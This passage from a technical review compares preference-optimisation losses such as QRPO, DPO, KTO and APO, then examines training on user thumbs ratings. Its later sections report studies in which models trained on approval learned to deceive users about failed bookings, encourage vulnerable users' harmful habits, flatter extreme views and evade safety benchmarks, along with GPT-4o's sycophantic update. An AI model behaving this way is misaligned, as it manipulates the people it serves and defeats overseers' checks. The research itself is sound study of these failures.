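$Z(x)$ is hard to estimate by sampling from the reference model. It is the average of $e^{s/\beta}$ over the model's responses, and at $\beta=0.1$ a response that scores 1 point higher counts 22,000 times as much, so rare high scores dominate the average. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that if scores follow a standard normal distribution, a reasonable estimate would take about $10^{40}$ samples.

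Their method, quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO), changes the score so that the constant is known in advance. It replaces each score with its quantile $q$, the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. A response that ties or beats 80 per cent of them has $q=0.8$. If ties are rare, the quantiles of the reference model's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original scores looked like. The average of $e^{q/\beta}$ is then a simple integral:

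$$Z=\int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt=\Big[\beta e^{t/\beta}\Big]_0^1=\beta\,\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big)$$

At $\beta=0.1$ this is $0.1\,(e^{10}-1)$, or about 2,203, and its logarithm is 7.7. The target log-ratio is therefore

$$r^*=\frac{q}{\beta}-\log Z=10q-7.7$$

| Quantile of the response | Target log-ratio (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1 | +2.3 |
| 0.9 | +1.3 |
| 0.77 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −2.7 |
| 0 | −7.7 |

The loss is $\beta^2$ times the squared difference between the target and actual log-ratios. Only responses in the top 23 per cent become more likely, and none becomes more than ten times as likely. The best policy has a KL divergence of 1.3 nats from the reference model, and its responses have an average quantile of 0.9. Matrenok and colleagues compare this to generating $1/\beta+1$ responses (11 here) and keeping the best one.

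In QRPO, a response's quantile is its win rate against the reference model, with the scores deciding each comparison. QRPO therefore has the same best policy as IPO would if the compared responses came from the reference model and the higher score always won. But QRPO sets a target for each response's log-ratio, not just for the margin between two responses as IPO does. If a high-scoring response loses probability, QRPO's loss rises, and training pushes the probability back up.

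To use QRPO, a developer needs prompts with scored responses, plus some scored responses from the reference model for each prompt. A file of past ratings isn't enough, because the developer also needs a way to score the reference model's responses. Once those responses are scored, training needs no second network and no new text.

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with three paired losses: DPO, SimPO and REBEL. SimPO has no reference model and averages log-probabilities over tokens. REBEL fits the margin to the difference in scores. The team trained 225 models with each method and chose the best on a validation set. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent.

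| Model and dataset | Starting model | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 18.1 | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 18.1 | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 27.6 | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 27.2 | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |

QRPO scored highest on Llama and roughly tied with SimPO on Mistral. On LeetCode programming problems, its solutions passed 32.7 per cent of tests, compared with 30.2 for DPO and 20.9 for the starting model. Fine-tuning the starting model only on correct solutions lowered its score to 18.8. The comparison left out KTO and DRO, so it doesn't show whether QRPO is the best way to learn from single responses.

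Numerical scores may also have contributed little to the chat results. On Magpie-Air, the researchers estimated each quantile from one response sampled from the reference model, so it could only be 0 or 1. In effect, each training response was labelled good or bad, depending on whether it scored at least as high as that sample. Using more samples hardly helped on this dataset, because its responses came from a stronger model and usually scored higher anyway. More samples helped more when the reference model had generated the training responses.

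Matrenok and colleagues report that QRPO is less biased towards long answers than DPO and SimPO, because it learns from a reward model designed to resist that bias. They found little correlation between length and implicit reward in the Llama model trained on Magpie-Air. But on UltraFeedback, QRPO's Llama model had a raw win rate of 65.6 per cent and a length-adjusted win rate of 49.8 per cent, a gap that usually means the answers are long.

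Quantiles have two weaknesses. First, they discard the size of the differences between scores, so when all the responses to a prompt are about equally good, they stretch tiny and perhaps random differences over the whole range from 0 to 1. Second, the formula for $Z$ is wrong when scores tie. Suppose 80 per cent of the reference model's solutions to a hard problem fail every test and the rest pass them all. A failed solution then has a quantile of 0.8, and the formula gives it a target of +0.3 nats, so training would make failure slightly more likely. The correct constant gives a target of −0.8 nats. Matrenok and colleagues derive a version of the formula for scores with few possible values, but they treated the LeetCode pass rates as continuous.

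### QRPO in the Apertus models

QRPO has been used at large scale at least once, to train Swiss AI's *Apertus 70B 2509*, an open multilingual model with 70 billion parameters. Its model card lists supervised fine-tuning and QRPO as its post-training. The technical report, *Apertus* (2025), describes how the developers scored responses on controversial topics. They gave another model, Qwen3-32B, a charter of eleven principles and asked it to rate each response from 1 to 9. They then averaged all nine ratings, weighted by the probability Qwen3-32B gave each, instead of taking the most likely one. For example, probabilities of 60 per cent for 7 and 40 per cent for 8 give a score of 7.4. Averaging avoids most ties, which suits QRPO.

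The developers also found that the judge was slightly more accurate when it compared two responses than when it rated them one at a time, so they used ratings to find the five best responses and comparisons to rank those five. QRPO can use this ranking directly because it needs only the order of the responses, whereas DRO would need a number for each.

The next version of Apertus dropped QRPO. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) lists a stage of reinforcement learning, followed by DPO for preference alignment and another method, SDPO, for alignment with the charter. So much of the training changed at once that the switch isn't evidence that QRPO had failed. The first Apertus also doesn't show that QRPO beats DPO at that model size.

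## Comparing paired and single-label losses under equal tuning

Most of the results so far come from papers that proposed a new loss and used DPO as the baseline, so the researchers had more reason to tune the new loss carefully than to tune DPO. A fair comparison uses the same starting model and data for every loss, but searches for the best $\beta$ and learning rate for each one separately. Separate searches are needed because the same $\beta$ restrains IPO more than DPO, and KTO usually needs a higher learning rate than either.

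The searches should also be about the same size. If chance alone gives each run's score a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 7 runs will score about 1.4 points above average, and the best of 36 about 2.1. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that KTO takes a lot of compute to tune because it has two class weights as well as $\beta$. With an optimiser like AdamW, only the ratio of the weights matters much, but trying three ratios still expands a grid from 24 runs to 72.

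Judges tend to prefer long answers, so win rates need an adjustment for length. Scores also need error bars, ideally from repeated training runs. Most papers estimate only the error from the limited number of test questions, which leaves out variation between training runs.

### Pointwise losses that train on pairs

A pairwise loss, such as DPO or IPO, depends only on the margin between two responses. A pointwise loss, such as KTO, scores each response by itself, but it can still train on pairs. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, propose a pointwise loss for pairs called APO-zero. Writing $r_w$ and $r_l$ for the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses, it is

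$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}}=-\sigma(\beta r_w)+\sigma(\beta r_l)$$

This is KTO in disguise. Split a pair into a good and a bad response, set both class weights to 1 and fix the reference point at zero. The two KTO losses then add up to

$$\big[1-\sigma(\beta r_w)\big]+\big[1-\sigma(-\beta r_l)\big]=1-\sigma(\beta r_w)+\sigma(\beta r_l)$$

because $1-\sigma(-z)=\sigma(z)$. The result is APO-zero's loss plus 1, and adding a constant doesn't affect training.

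APO-zero always raises the preferred response's probability, which helps only if that response is better than what the model would have written. For preferred responses that are worse than the model's own, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose APO-down, $\sigma(\beta r_w)-\sigma(\beta(r_w-r_l))$, which should lower the probability of both responses, but lower the rejected one's more.

They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on four sets of pairs built from the same 32,000 prompts. The table gives the largest change over 18 epochs in the score on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The KTO column uses the KL divergence as the reference point.

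| Training pairs | DPO | KTO on pairs | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other models' responses, mostly weaker | +1.10 | −1.00 | +0.80 | +2.70 |
| Two of the model's own responses | +4.00 | +2.45 | +4.65 | +3.65 |
| The model's own response and GPT-4 Turbo's revision of it | +0.55 | +2.15 | +7.65 | −1.05 |
| The model's own response and a stronger model's fresh answer | −5.00 | −1.20 | −1.70 | −6.50 |

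As predicted, APO-down did best when the preferred responses were weak, and APO-zero did best when they were strong revisions. KTO and APO-zero differ here only in the reference point, yet APO-zero gained 5.5 points more from the revisions. On a later version of the benchmark, with different questions, that lead was only 1.3 points. Every loss used $\beta=0.1$ and the same learning rate, so the experiment is better evidence about matching the loss to the data than about which loss is best.

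The same reasoning may explain why KTO seemed to need no supervised fine-tuning beforehand. KTO raises the probability of good responses, much as fine-tuning does, while DPO can lower its loss just by widening the margin between good and bad responses, without making the good ones more likely.

Another pointwise loss comes from a classification task. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, train the policy as a classifier that guesses whether a response came from the optimal policy or from the reference model. For a pair, their noise contrastive alignment (NCA) loss is

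$$-\log\sigma(\beta r_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\beta r_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\beta r_l)$$

The first term raises the preferred response's log-ratio and the second lowers it. They balance when $\sigma(\beta r_w)=\tfrac23$, at a log-ratio of $\log(2)/\beta$, or 6.9 nats for $\beta=0.1$. NCA therefore gives the preferred response a finite, positive target but sets none for the rejected response, so the margin can still grow without limit.

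NCA can also use several scored responses to a prompt, with weights that grow exponentially with the score. On UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt, people preferred the NCA model 59.4 per cent of the time to an ordinary DPO model trained on only two of the four. Chen and colleagues also trained a DPO model by pairing the best response with each of the other three. It won 58.1 per cent of the time against the ordinary DPO model, so most of NCA's gain probably came from the extra responses.

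NCA's results look more impressive on UltraInteract, a dataset of paired solutions to reasoning problems. NCA raised a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model's average on eight benchmarks from 24.5 to 35.7, while DPO raised it only to 25.5. NCA also raised the larger Mixtral model's average from 56.3 to 57.9, while DPO lowered it to 50.1. Chen and colleagues think NCA did better because it kept the probability of the correct solutions high. But nearly all of its lead on the smaller model came from three sets of school word problems, and DPO did better on HumanEval, a programming benchmark.

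### Eight losses with separate searches

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, a 2026 conference paper by Alexey Gorbatovski and colleagues, compares four pairwise losses with four pointwise ones and tunes each. The pairwise losses are DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, which compares the odds $\pi/(1-\pi)$ of the two responses. The pointwise ones are APO-zero, NCA, ASFT and Cal-DPO. ASFT applies cross-entropy to the same odds as ORPO. Cal-DPO takes a DPO-style loss and adds squared errors that pull the two log-ratios towards $\pm1/(2\beta)$. The DPO-style term is pairwise, but at Cal-DPO's best settings it was far smaller than the squared errors.

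In the main experiments, Gorbatovski and colleagues followed supervised fine-tuning with one epoch of training on 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or 73,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They tried at least six values of $\beta$ for each loss, usually with three or four learning rates. The tuning made a large difference. For example, adding $\beta$ to ASFT, which originally had none, raised its win rate on the summaries by 43 points.

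The next table gives each loss's best result. The first four columns show percentage win rates for Llama models, adjusted for length on AlpacaEval 2. The last column shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen 2.5 14B.

| Loss | Summaries, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | Arena-Hard, 8B | Mathematics, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (pairwise) | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 32.8 |
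| IPO (pairwise) | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 | 32.3 |
| SimPO (pairwise) | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 31.5 |
| ORPO (pairwise) | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 32.8 |
| APO-zero (pointwise) | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 30.8 |
| NCA (pointwise) | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO (pointwise) | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 | 31.0 |
| ASFT (pointwise) | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 30.8 |

On the summaries, the win rates for seven of the eight losses are within 2.4 points of each other, and each win rate has a standard error of more than a point. The length-adjusted scores at 3B are also close. At 8B, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one. The same happened with Mistral 7B, on both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

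On mathematics, the scores of the pairwise and pointwise losses overlapped at 7B and separated at 14B. They still overlapped at 14B on the easy GSM8K problems, where Cal-DPO scored highest. The gap was clearer on harder sets such as MATH500, where the pairwise losses scored 54 to 55 per cent and the pointwise ones 50 to 51.

Length explains only part of the gap at 8B. On AlpacaEval, the pairwise losses led by an average of 7.4 points before the length adjustment and 5.1 points after it.

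Gorbatovski and colleagues also ran a permutation test. There are 70 ways to divide eight losses into two groups of four, and only one puts the four highest scores in the pairwise group. If the grouping made no difference, the pairwise losses would have the four highest scores one time in 70, which gives $p=0.014$, the lowest value the test can produce. They had the four highest scores on all four measures at 8B and on two of the four at 3B, with leads of about 1.5 points at 3B. The smaller model therefore shows a weaker version of the same pattern.

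The test can't rule out luck in training, because each setting had a single run. But the pairwise losses also score higher when each loss's three best settings are averaged, with 25.7 to 27.1 on AlpacaEval at 8B, compared with 20.3 to 22.8 for the pointwise losses. The size of the searches, if anything, favoured the pointwise losses, which had 24 to 36 settings each at 8B, compared with 18 for DPO and IPO and 7 for SimPO.

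The range of learning rates is a bigger worry, because several losses did best at the edge of the grid and might have done better outside it. APO-zero, NCA and Cal-DPO did best at 8B with the lowest rate, $3\times10^{-7}$, and DPO and IPO did best with the highest, $10^{-6}$.

This study's mathematics experiments, which used part of UltraInteract, also produced a different result for NCA. With both losses tuned, DPO beat NCA by 1.6 points on Qwen 2.5 7B and 2.0 points on the 14B model. The models differ from those in the NCA paper, but NCA's earlier lead was probably due partly to poor settings for DPO.

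IPO did about as well as DPO throughout, but its best $\beta$ on UltraFeedback was 0.001 for all three models, which sets the target margin at 500 nats. That target is too large to limit the policy much in one epoch. The result therefore shows that a squared error works about as well as DPO's logistic loss, but not that IPO's finite target is useful. There was little reason to distrust the labels, because GPT-4 had scored the UltraFeedback responses and GPT models judged most of the chat results. A smaller target margin might have worked better with noisy human labels.

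### Why comparing responses might help

Gorbatovski and colleagues think pointwise losses waste some of the model's capacity. A pairwise loss depends only on the margin between the two log-ratios, so shifting both by the same amount doesn't change it. It therefore pushes the preferred response's log-ratio up exactly as hard as it pushes the rejected one's down. A pointwise loss generally pushes them by unequal amounts, so it also pushes the average score for the prompt up or down.

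In the earlier example, a pair has log-ratios of −30 and −60 nats, with $\beta=0.1$. Because the pair already has a margin of 30 nats, DPO raises the log-probability of the preferred response with a weight of only 0.05, leaving out the factor $\beta$, and lowers that of the rejected response with the same weight. Cross-entropy raises the preferred response with a weight of 0.95 and gives the rejected one almost no weight. It therefore keeps training on a pair that is already in the right order, and a model with limited capacity may then learn less from the difficult pairs.

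This would explain why the gap depends on the task. If a task is easy, the model has enough capacity both to shift the averages and to rank the responses. If it is very hard, the model ranks them poorly with any loss. The capacity wasted on shifting the averages reduces ranking accuracy much only on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

The researchers tested this idea with the earlier toy experiment, which adds a bonus to both responses on some prompts. They trained tiny networks of several sizes and averaged 1,000 runs for each. With one hidden unit, the pairwise and pointwise losses performed about equally. With three, the pairwise losses were clearly more accurate, and with more than four the gap closed again. The pointwise losses also removed more of the bonus from the networks' scores, as the theory predicts. In the 8B language models, scores likewise varied more from prompt to prompt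 after pairwise training, while the results at 3B were mixed.

The toy experiment shows that the mechanism can produce this pattern. It is weaker evidence that the mechanism caused the gap in the language models, because the researchers matched network sizes to language models after seeing both sets of results. A language model also can't make every response to a prompt more likely, since the probabilities add up to one, so it can make the labelled responses more likely only by making the others less likely. Chen and colleagues designed NCA to do this. Gorbatovski and colleagues leave open whether removing the prompt-specific averages is harmful or useful in itself.

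The tuned settings also raise a problem for the capacity argument. APO-zero did best at 8B with $\beta=0.003$, where its loss is nearly linear in the log-ratio. If a pair's log-ratios are −100 and −200 nats, the loss's pulls on the two responses differ by only 6 per cent, so it behaves almost like a pairwise loss. At −300 and −600 nats, they differ by about 40 per cent. Unless log-ratios grew to several hundred nats, the capacity argument can't explain much of APO-zero's deficit, and the range of learning rates is a more likely cause.

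### What follows for KTO and for single labels

The study didn't include KTO itself, which estimates its reference point instead of fixing it at zero. Estimating it helped a little in the KTO paper's ablation, but not in D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' experiment with revisions. But at $\beta=0.003$ the choice of reference point should hardly matter, because moving it by 50 nats changes the gradient on responses at −100 or −200 nats by less than 5 per cent. With equal class weights, KTO would probably have scored close to APO-zero in this study.

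The grid also stopped at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, below the $5\times10^{-6}$ that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO. This gap may matter less than it seems, because a higher $\beta$ can offset a higher learning rate. The ratio of learning rate to $\beta$ is $10^{-4}$ for APO-zero's best run at 8B and $5\times10^{-5}$ for KTO's recommended settings with $\beta=0.1$.

The study used only paired training data, so it did not test data that exist only as single labels, which none of the four pairwise losses can use. If some prompts have both a good and a bad response, the finding is a reason to pair those responses and try DPO before splitting everything into single labels. It is also a reason to show raters two responses when the cost is similar.

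### Comparisons that include KTO

Early comparisons favoured KTO. In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO. CPO is a paired loss that drops the reference model and adds a fine-tuning term. After supervised fine-tuning, KTO scored 34.7 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 31.3 for IPO, 30.6 for DPO and 27.9 for CPO. Without that fine-tuning, KTO scored 42.2, DPO 36.0 and IPO 19.9. They concluded that KTO consistently beat the other methods, but when they started from an instruction-tuned model, IPO came first on MT-Bench in their table, with KTO and DPO tied behind it.

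Saeidi and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$ and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ for every loss. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' searches on the same dataset, DPO did best with $\beta$ between 0.003 and 0.01, and 0.1 was the highest value they tried. With $\beta=0.1$, IPO's target is 5 nats, which could easily hold back a base model that still has to learn how to answer questions. So Saeidi and colleagues compared KTO with versions of DPO and IPO that were probably far from their best.

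The same problem may explain some of KTO's lead in its original paper, where most methods shared DPO's default learning rate. Different benchmarks may explain some of the rest, since KTO's largest gain in that paper was on GSM8K, while pairwise losses have their clearest advantage in chat and harder mathematics. Given APO-zero's results, KTO still seems unlikely to have a general advantage over a well-tuned DPO.

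A newer comparison includes KTO but again gives every loss the same settings. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on pairs of their own solutions to GSM8K problems, with $\beta=0.1$ and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. These are the GSM8K scores in per cent:

| Model size | Starting model | DPO | IPO | KTO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 19.6 | 34.0 | 34.5 | 33.8 | 26.1 |
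| 1.5B | 31.2 | 49.1 | 52.2 | 51.2 | 38.7 |
| 7B | 75.8 | 83.9 | 81.4 | 80.2 | 85.8 |

KTO was 2 points ahead of DPO at 1.5B and nearly 4 behind at 7B. SimPO came last at the two smaller sizes and first at 7B. Like other losses that average over tokens, SimPO needs a much larger $\beta$. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that $\beta = 20$ worked best for mathematics with Qwen 2.5, which is 200 times the value used here. SimPO's poor scores on the smaller models may therefore come from its settings.

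Li also trained 20 losses, including DPO, five times each at 1.5B parameters. None beat DPO by a statistically significant amount after correcting for the number of comparisons. But the test was not very sensitive. DPO's scores varied by 2.3 points from run to run, and a loss with steadier scores would have needed a lead of roughly 6 points to reach significance. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points was not significant. The results rule out a dramatic improvement over DPO from any of these losses at these settings, but they don't show that the losses perform equally well.

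Li's original error bars were misleading for another reason. A bug in how the software passed random seeds to the data loader made runs with different seeds identical, so the variation between them was zero. Getting exactly the same score from two seeds is a reason to check for this bug before trusting the result.

Tuning $\beta$ for each loss doesn't settle the comparison either. *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* (2025) compares DPO, IPO, SimPO, ORPO and KTO on emotional-support conversations. It adjusts each loss's own settings, including KTO's class weights, but otherwise keeps DPO's training settings. All five losses worked, and some of the alternatives beat DPO. None of these studies fully tunes KTO's learning rate, $\beta$ and class weights and tunes DPO equally thoroughly.

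### Which losses released models use

Developers of open models have mostly stayed with DPO and its close relatives. *From Base to Reasoning Model*, Pluralis' account of its own training pipeline, lists DPO and APO as examples of the preference stage in pipelines like those of SmolLM3 and OLMo 3. Tülu 3 used DPO with averaged log-ratios. The first Apertus, which used QRPO, is an exception. None of these recipes includes KTO or IPO, though APO-zero's loss is nearly the same as KTO's.

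Such choices are only weak evidence of a method's quality, because developers have practical reasons to keep one that already works. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), written by the team behind SmolLM3, advises changing a proven baseline only after a test shows that the change helps. A developer following this advice would adopt a new loss only if it helped on their own model and data, and in most of the comparisons above the gain over a tuned DPO was small or absent.

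Researchers have also turned to the data. Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, place IPO, APO, SimPO and several others in an "algorithm zoo" of 2023 and 2024, then discuss what makes a pair useful. In their example, a model initially scored 76.0 per cent on grade-school mathematics. Fine-tuning it on weak responses lowered the score to 46.4 per cent, but using weak data in pairs with DPO raised it to 81.5 per cent. A model can evidently learn from the contrast between two responses even when it could write better ones itself. A loss like KTO or APO-zero is riskier with such data because it pushes the model towards the weak response labelled good.

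## Using approval from real users as the label

Thumbs up and thumbs down from a chatbot's users are cheap labels for losses such as KTO and BCO, but a click shows only that one user liked or disliked an answer at the time. If users like the wrong answers, training the model to fit their clicks well will make it worse.

### Who rates, and when

Users rarely rate a chatbot's responses. *UXBench* (2026), a benchmark of user experience, reports that likes and dislikes were extremely sparse in a random sample of 400,000 conversation turns, probably because users gain little by giving them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) reports that about 0.1 per cent of the Meta AI chatbot's messages received a heart.

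Users who leave ratings are often unusually pleased or annoyed. Morandi and Viswanathan cite a deployed system in which ratings suggested a quality of 34 per cent, while their own earlier publication put its true quality at 83 per cent. If self-selection explains the whole gap, dissatisfied users were more than nine times as likely to rate as satisfied ones.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built classifiers to predict thumbs up and found several biases. Users often ignored an early clarifying question and rewarded the final answer, so the classifiers scored long answers above useful questions. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common. The classifiers relied too heavily on how happy the user already was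 before the latest response. The ratio of thumbs up to thumbs down also varied by topic, and reweighting by prompt can correct only this last bias.

### Approval and benefit

People like being agreed with. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's answers about 9 per cent higher in quality than a less agreeable model's, and they trusted the sycophantic model more. The result was the same for hypothetical scenarios and live conversations.

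Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed over 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated. Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the model, had a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. But when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that didn't reflect their values, ratings were well below average. Many of these users had already expressed regret, for example after sending a message that Claude had drafted. Ratings can therefore reflect harm, but only if the user notices it before rating.

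This study can't show that the same users would have rated a more careful answer lower, because they never saw one. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, so it's unclear which response led to a given rating.

Users can't see some errors. If a chatbot says it has booked a flight, the user sees the same message whether or not the booking went through, and is equally likely to approve. More ratings of this kind won't help, so the developer needs other information, such as the booking system's log or a second rating after the travel date.

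### Manipulation learned from simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of repeatedly training a model on user approval with KTO. They built four kinds of conversation in which bad behaviour could earn good ratings.

| Conversation | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
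| Therapy | The user is tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, gambling or violence | To encourage it |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see this | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
| Politics | The user asks a question that reveals their opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

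Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations. In each round, the current policy replied to a sample of them, and another language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers labelled the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations good and the lowest-rated sixteenth bad, discarded the rest, and trained for one epoch of KTO with $\beta=0.1$. They then used the new policy to produce the next round's conversations, and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising.

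The first policy was Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of these situations. It learned the harmful behaviours within a few rounds, even though it could discover them only through random variation in its replies. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned them too. Williams and colleagues argue that the cause is the feedback, not KTO. Their early experiments support this, because fine-tuning on only the best conversations produced similar results more slowly.

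In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then changed the therapy conversations so that only some users did. Even when these vulnerable users made up just 2 per cent of the total, the policy learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else sensible advice.

The policy could tell vulnerable users from others because the prompt included notes about each user, which described the vulnerable ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. In follow-up tests where half the users were vulnerable, it also learned to recognise them by a less revealing detail, their favourite colour. When the notes and opening messages gave no clue, it had to work out who was vulnerable during the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 per cent of those with other users.

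The researchers' labelling method may have given a small group of users more influence. Their published algorithm ranks all conversations together and keeps the top 6.25 per cent as good examples. If the 2 per cent of users who are vulnerable give the highest ratings, they could supply almost a third of those examples. Something similar could happen with real users if vulnerable people rate more often than others.

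### Safeguards that helped or failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing in public safety data. This barely reduced the harm in the therapy conversations, even when safety data made up 75 per cent of the training set, probably because it contained few similar prompts and so did little to counteract the user labels that were wrong. The added data did improve the models' scores on safety benchmarks, which made them look safer than they were.

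Next, they had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a simple instruction, a list of principles, a five-point harm scale, and relabelling the removed conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the policy from lying about bookings, but the policy learned to discourage users from booking instead. GPT-4o mini missed many of these subtler cases, even though it could see the tool's error and was explicitly told that hiding it was deceptive. In the therapy and political conversations, filtering removed most of the harmful examples, but the policy learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

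Filtering can also discard labels that are right. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had models revise their answers with and without seeing users' written complaints. On real conversations, seeing the complaints raised the share of problems fixed from 70 to 89 per cent for a large model and from 26 to 53 per cent for a small one. A strong language model then compared the two revisions in cases where only the one made with feedback had fixed the problem. It preferred that revision only 34 per cent of the time for the large model and 54 per cent for the small one. These figures are rough, because human checks agreed only weakly with the automated measure of whether a problem was fixed. The study also tested revisions, not training, and a written complaint is much more informative than a thumbs down.

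Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity didn't catch the manipulation either. The harmful models often scored about the same as the original, and when 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, there was no difference. When the researchers prompted one trained model to reason before answering, its reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so reading a model's reasoning might not help much.

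### What simulated users can establish

The experiments show that training with KTO can produce manipulative behaviour even if only a small minority of users reward it. They don't show how many real users would reward it. Some of the situations are also artificial. For instance, the booking tool always fails, and simulated users who follow harmful advice tend to have a good experience, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic.

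The simulation also leaves out self-selection, because every conversation gets a rating. If real users rated only one message in a thousand, a developer would need a thousand times as many messages to collect the same number of ratings. That would slow the loop, but large chatbots have enough traffic to compensate. Testing the whole loop on real people would be expensive, and for conversations about drugs or violence it would be hard to justify ethically.

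### Training on reactions from real users

Han and colleagues did train on real reactions, though not with KTO. They trained a reward model to predict whether a message would get a heart, using cross-entropy on a million messages, 10 per cent of which had received a heart. They then trained Llama 3 70B with this reward model and two others, for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3). In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

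| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Unsafe responses, % | Responses containing "bye", % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7 | 2.8 |

Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one in the training data. The model therefore learned to end conversations. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the one with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. Response length hardly changed, so a check for padding would not have detected the problem.

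The smaller gain in hearts is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 to 19 per cent. It's also unclear whether users were better off. People who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active in their second week, but that doesn't show that training a model to get more hearts makes people return. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual responses from false ones, so Han and colleagues considered it useful only for tone and style.

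They separately tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained without pairs. They took pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, kept one response from each, and labelled it good or bad. Accuracy at ranking responses fell by only 3 per cent, and the gap shrank as the dataset grew. With enough data, the lack of pairs may therefore matter less than which responses users approve of.

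Nie and colleagues were more cautious. They decided their thumbs classifiers were too easy to exploit as a reward in reinforcement learning, and used the thumbs-up classifier only to help choose examples for fine-tuning. Most of the versions they released increased engagement in live tests. But engagement was also the team's goal, so these tests can't show whether users benefited.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

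On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this change, combined with others involving memory and newer data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI published no test that separated the effects of these changes, so it isn't known how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

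OpenAI described reinforcement learning with several reward signals and did not say that it used KTO. The incident is therefore evidence about using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as labels, not about the KTO loss.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because none of the automated evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy. Users in a small live test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because the other results were positive. The live test was flawed because its measures included thumbs ratings, which make a model look better if it has learned to win thumbs up by flattering people.

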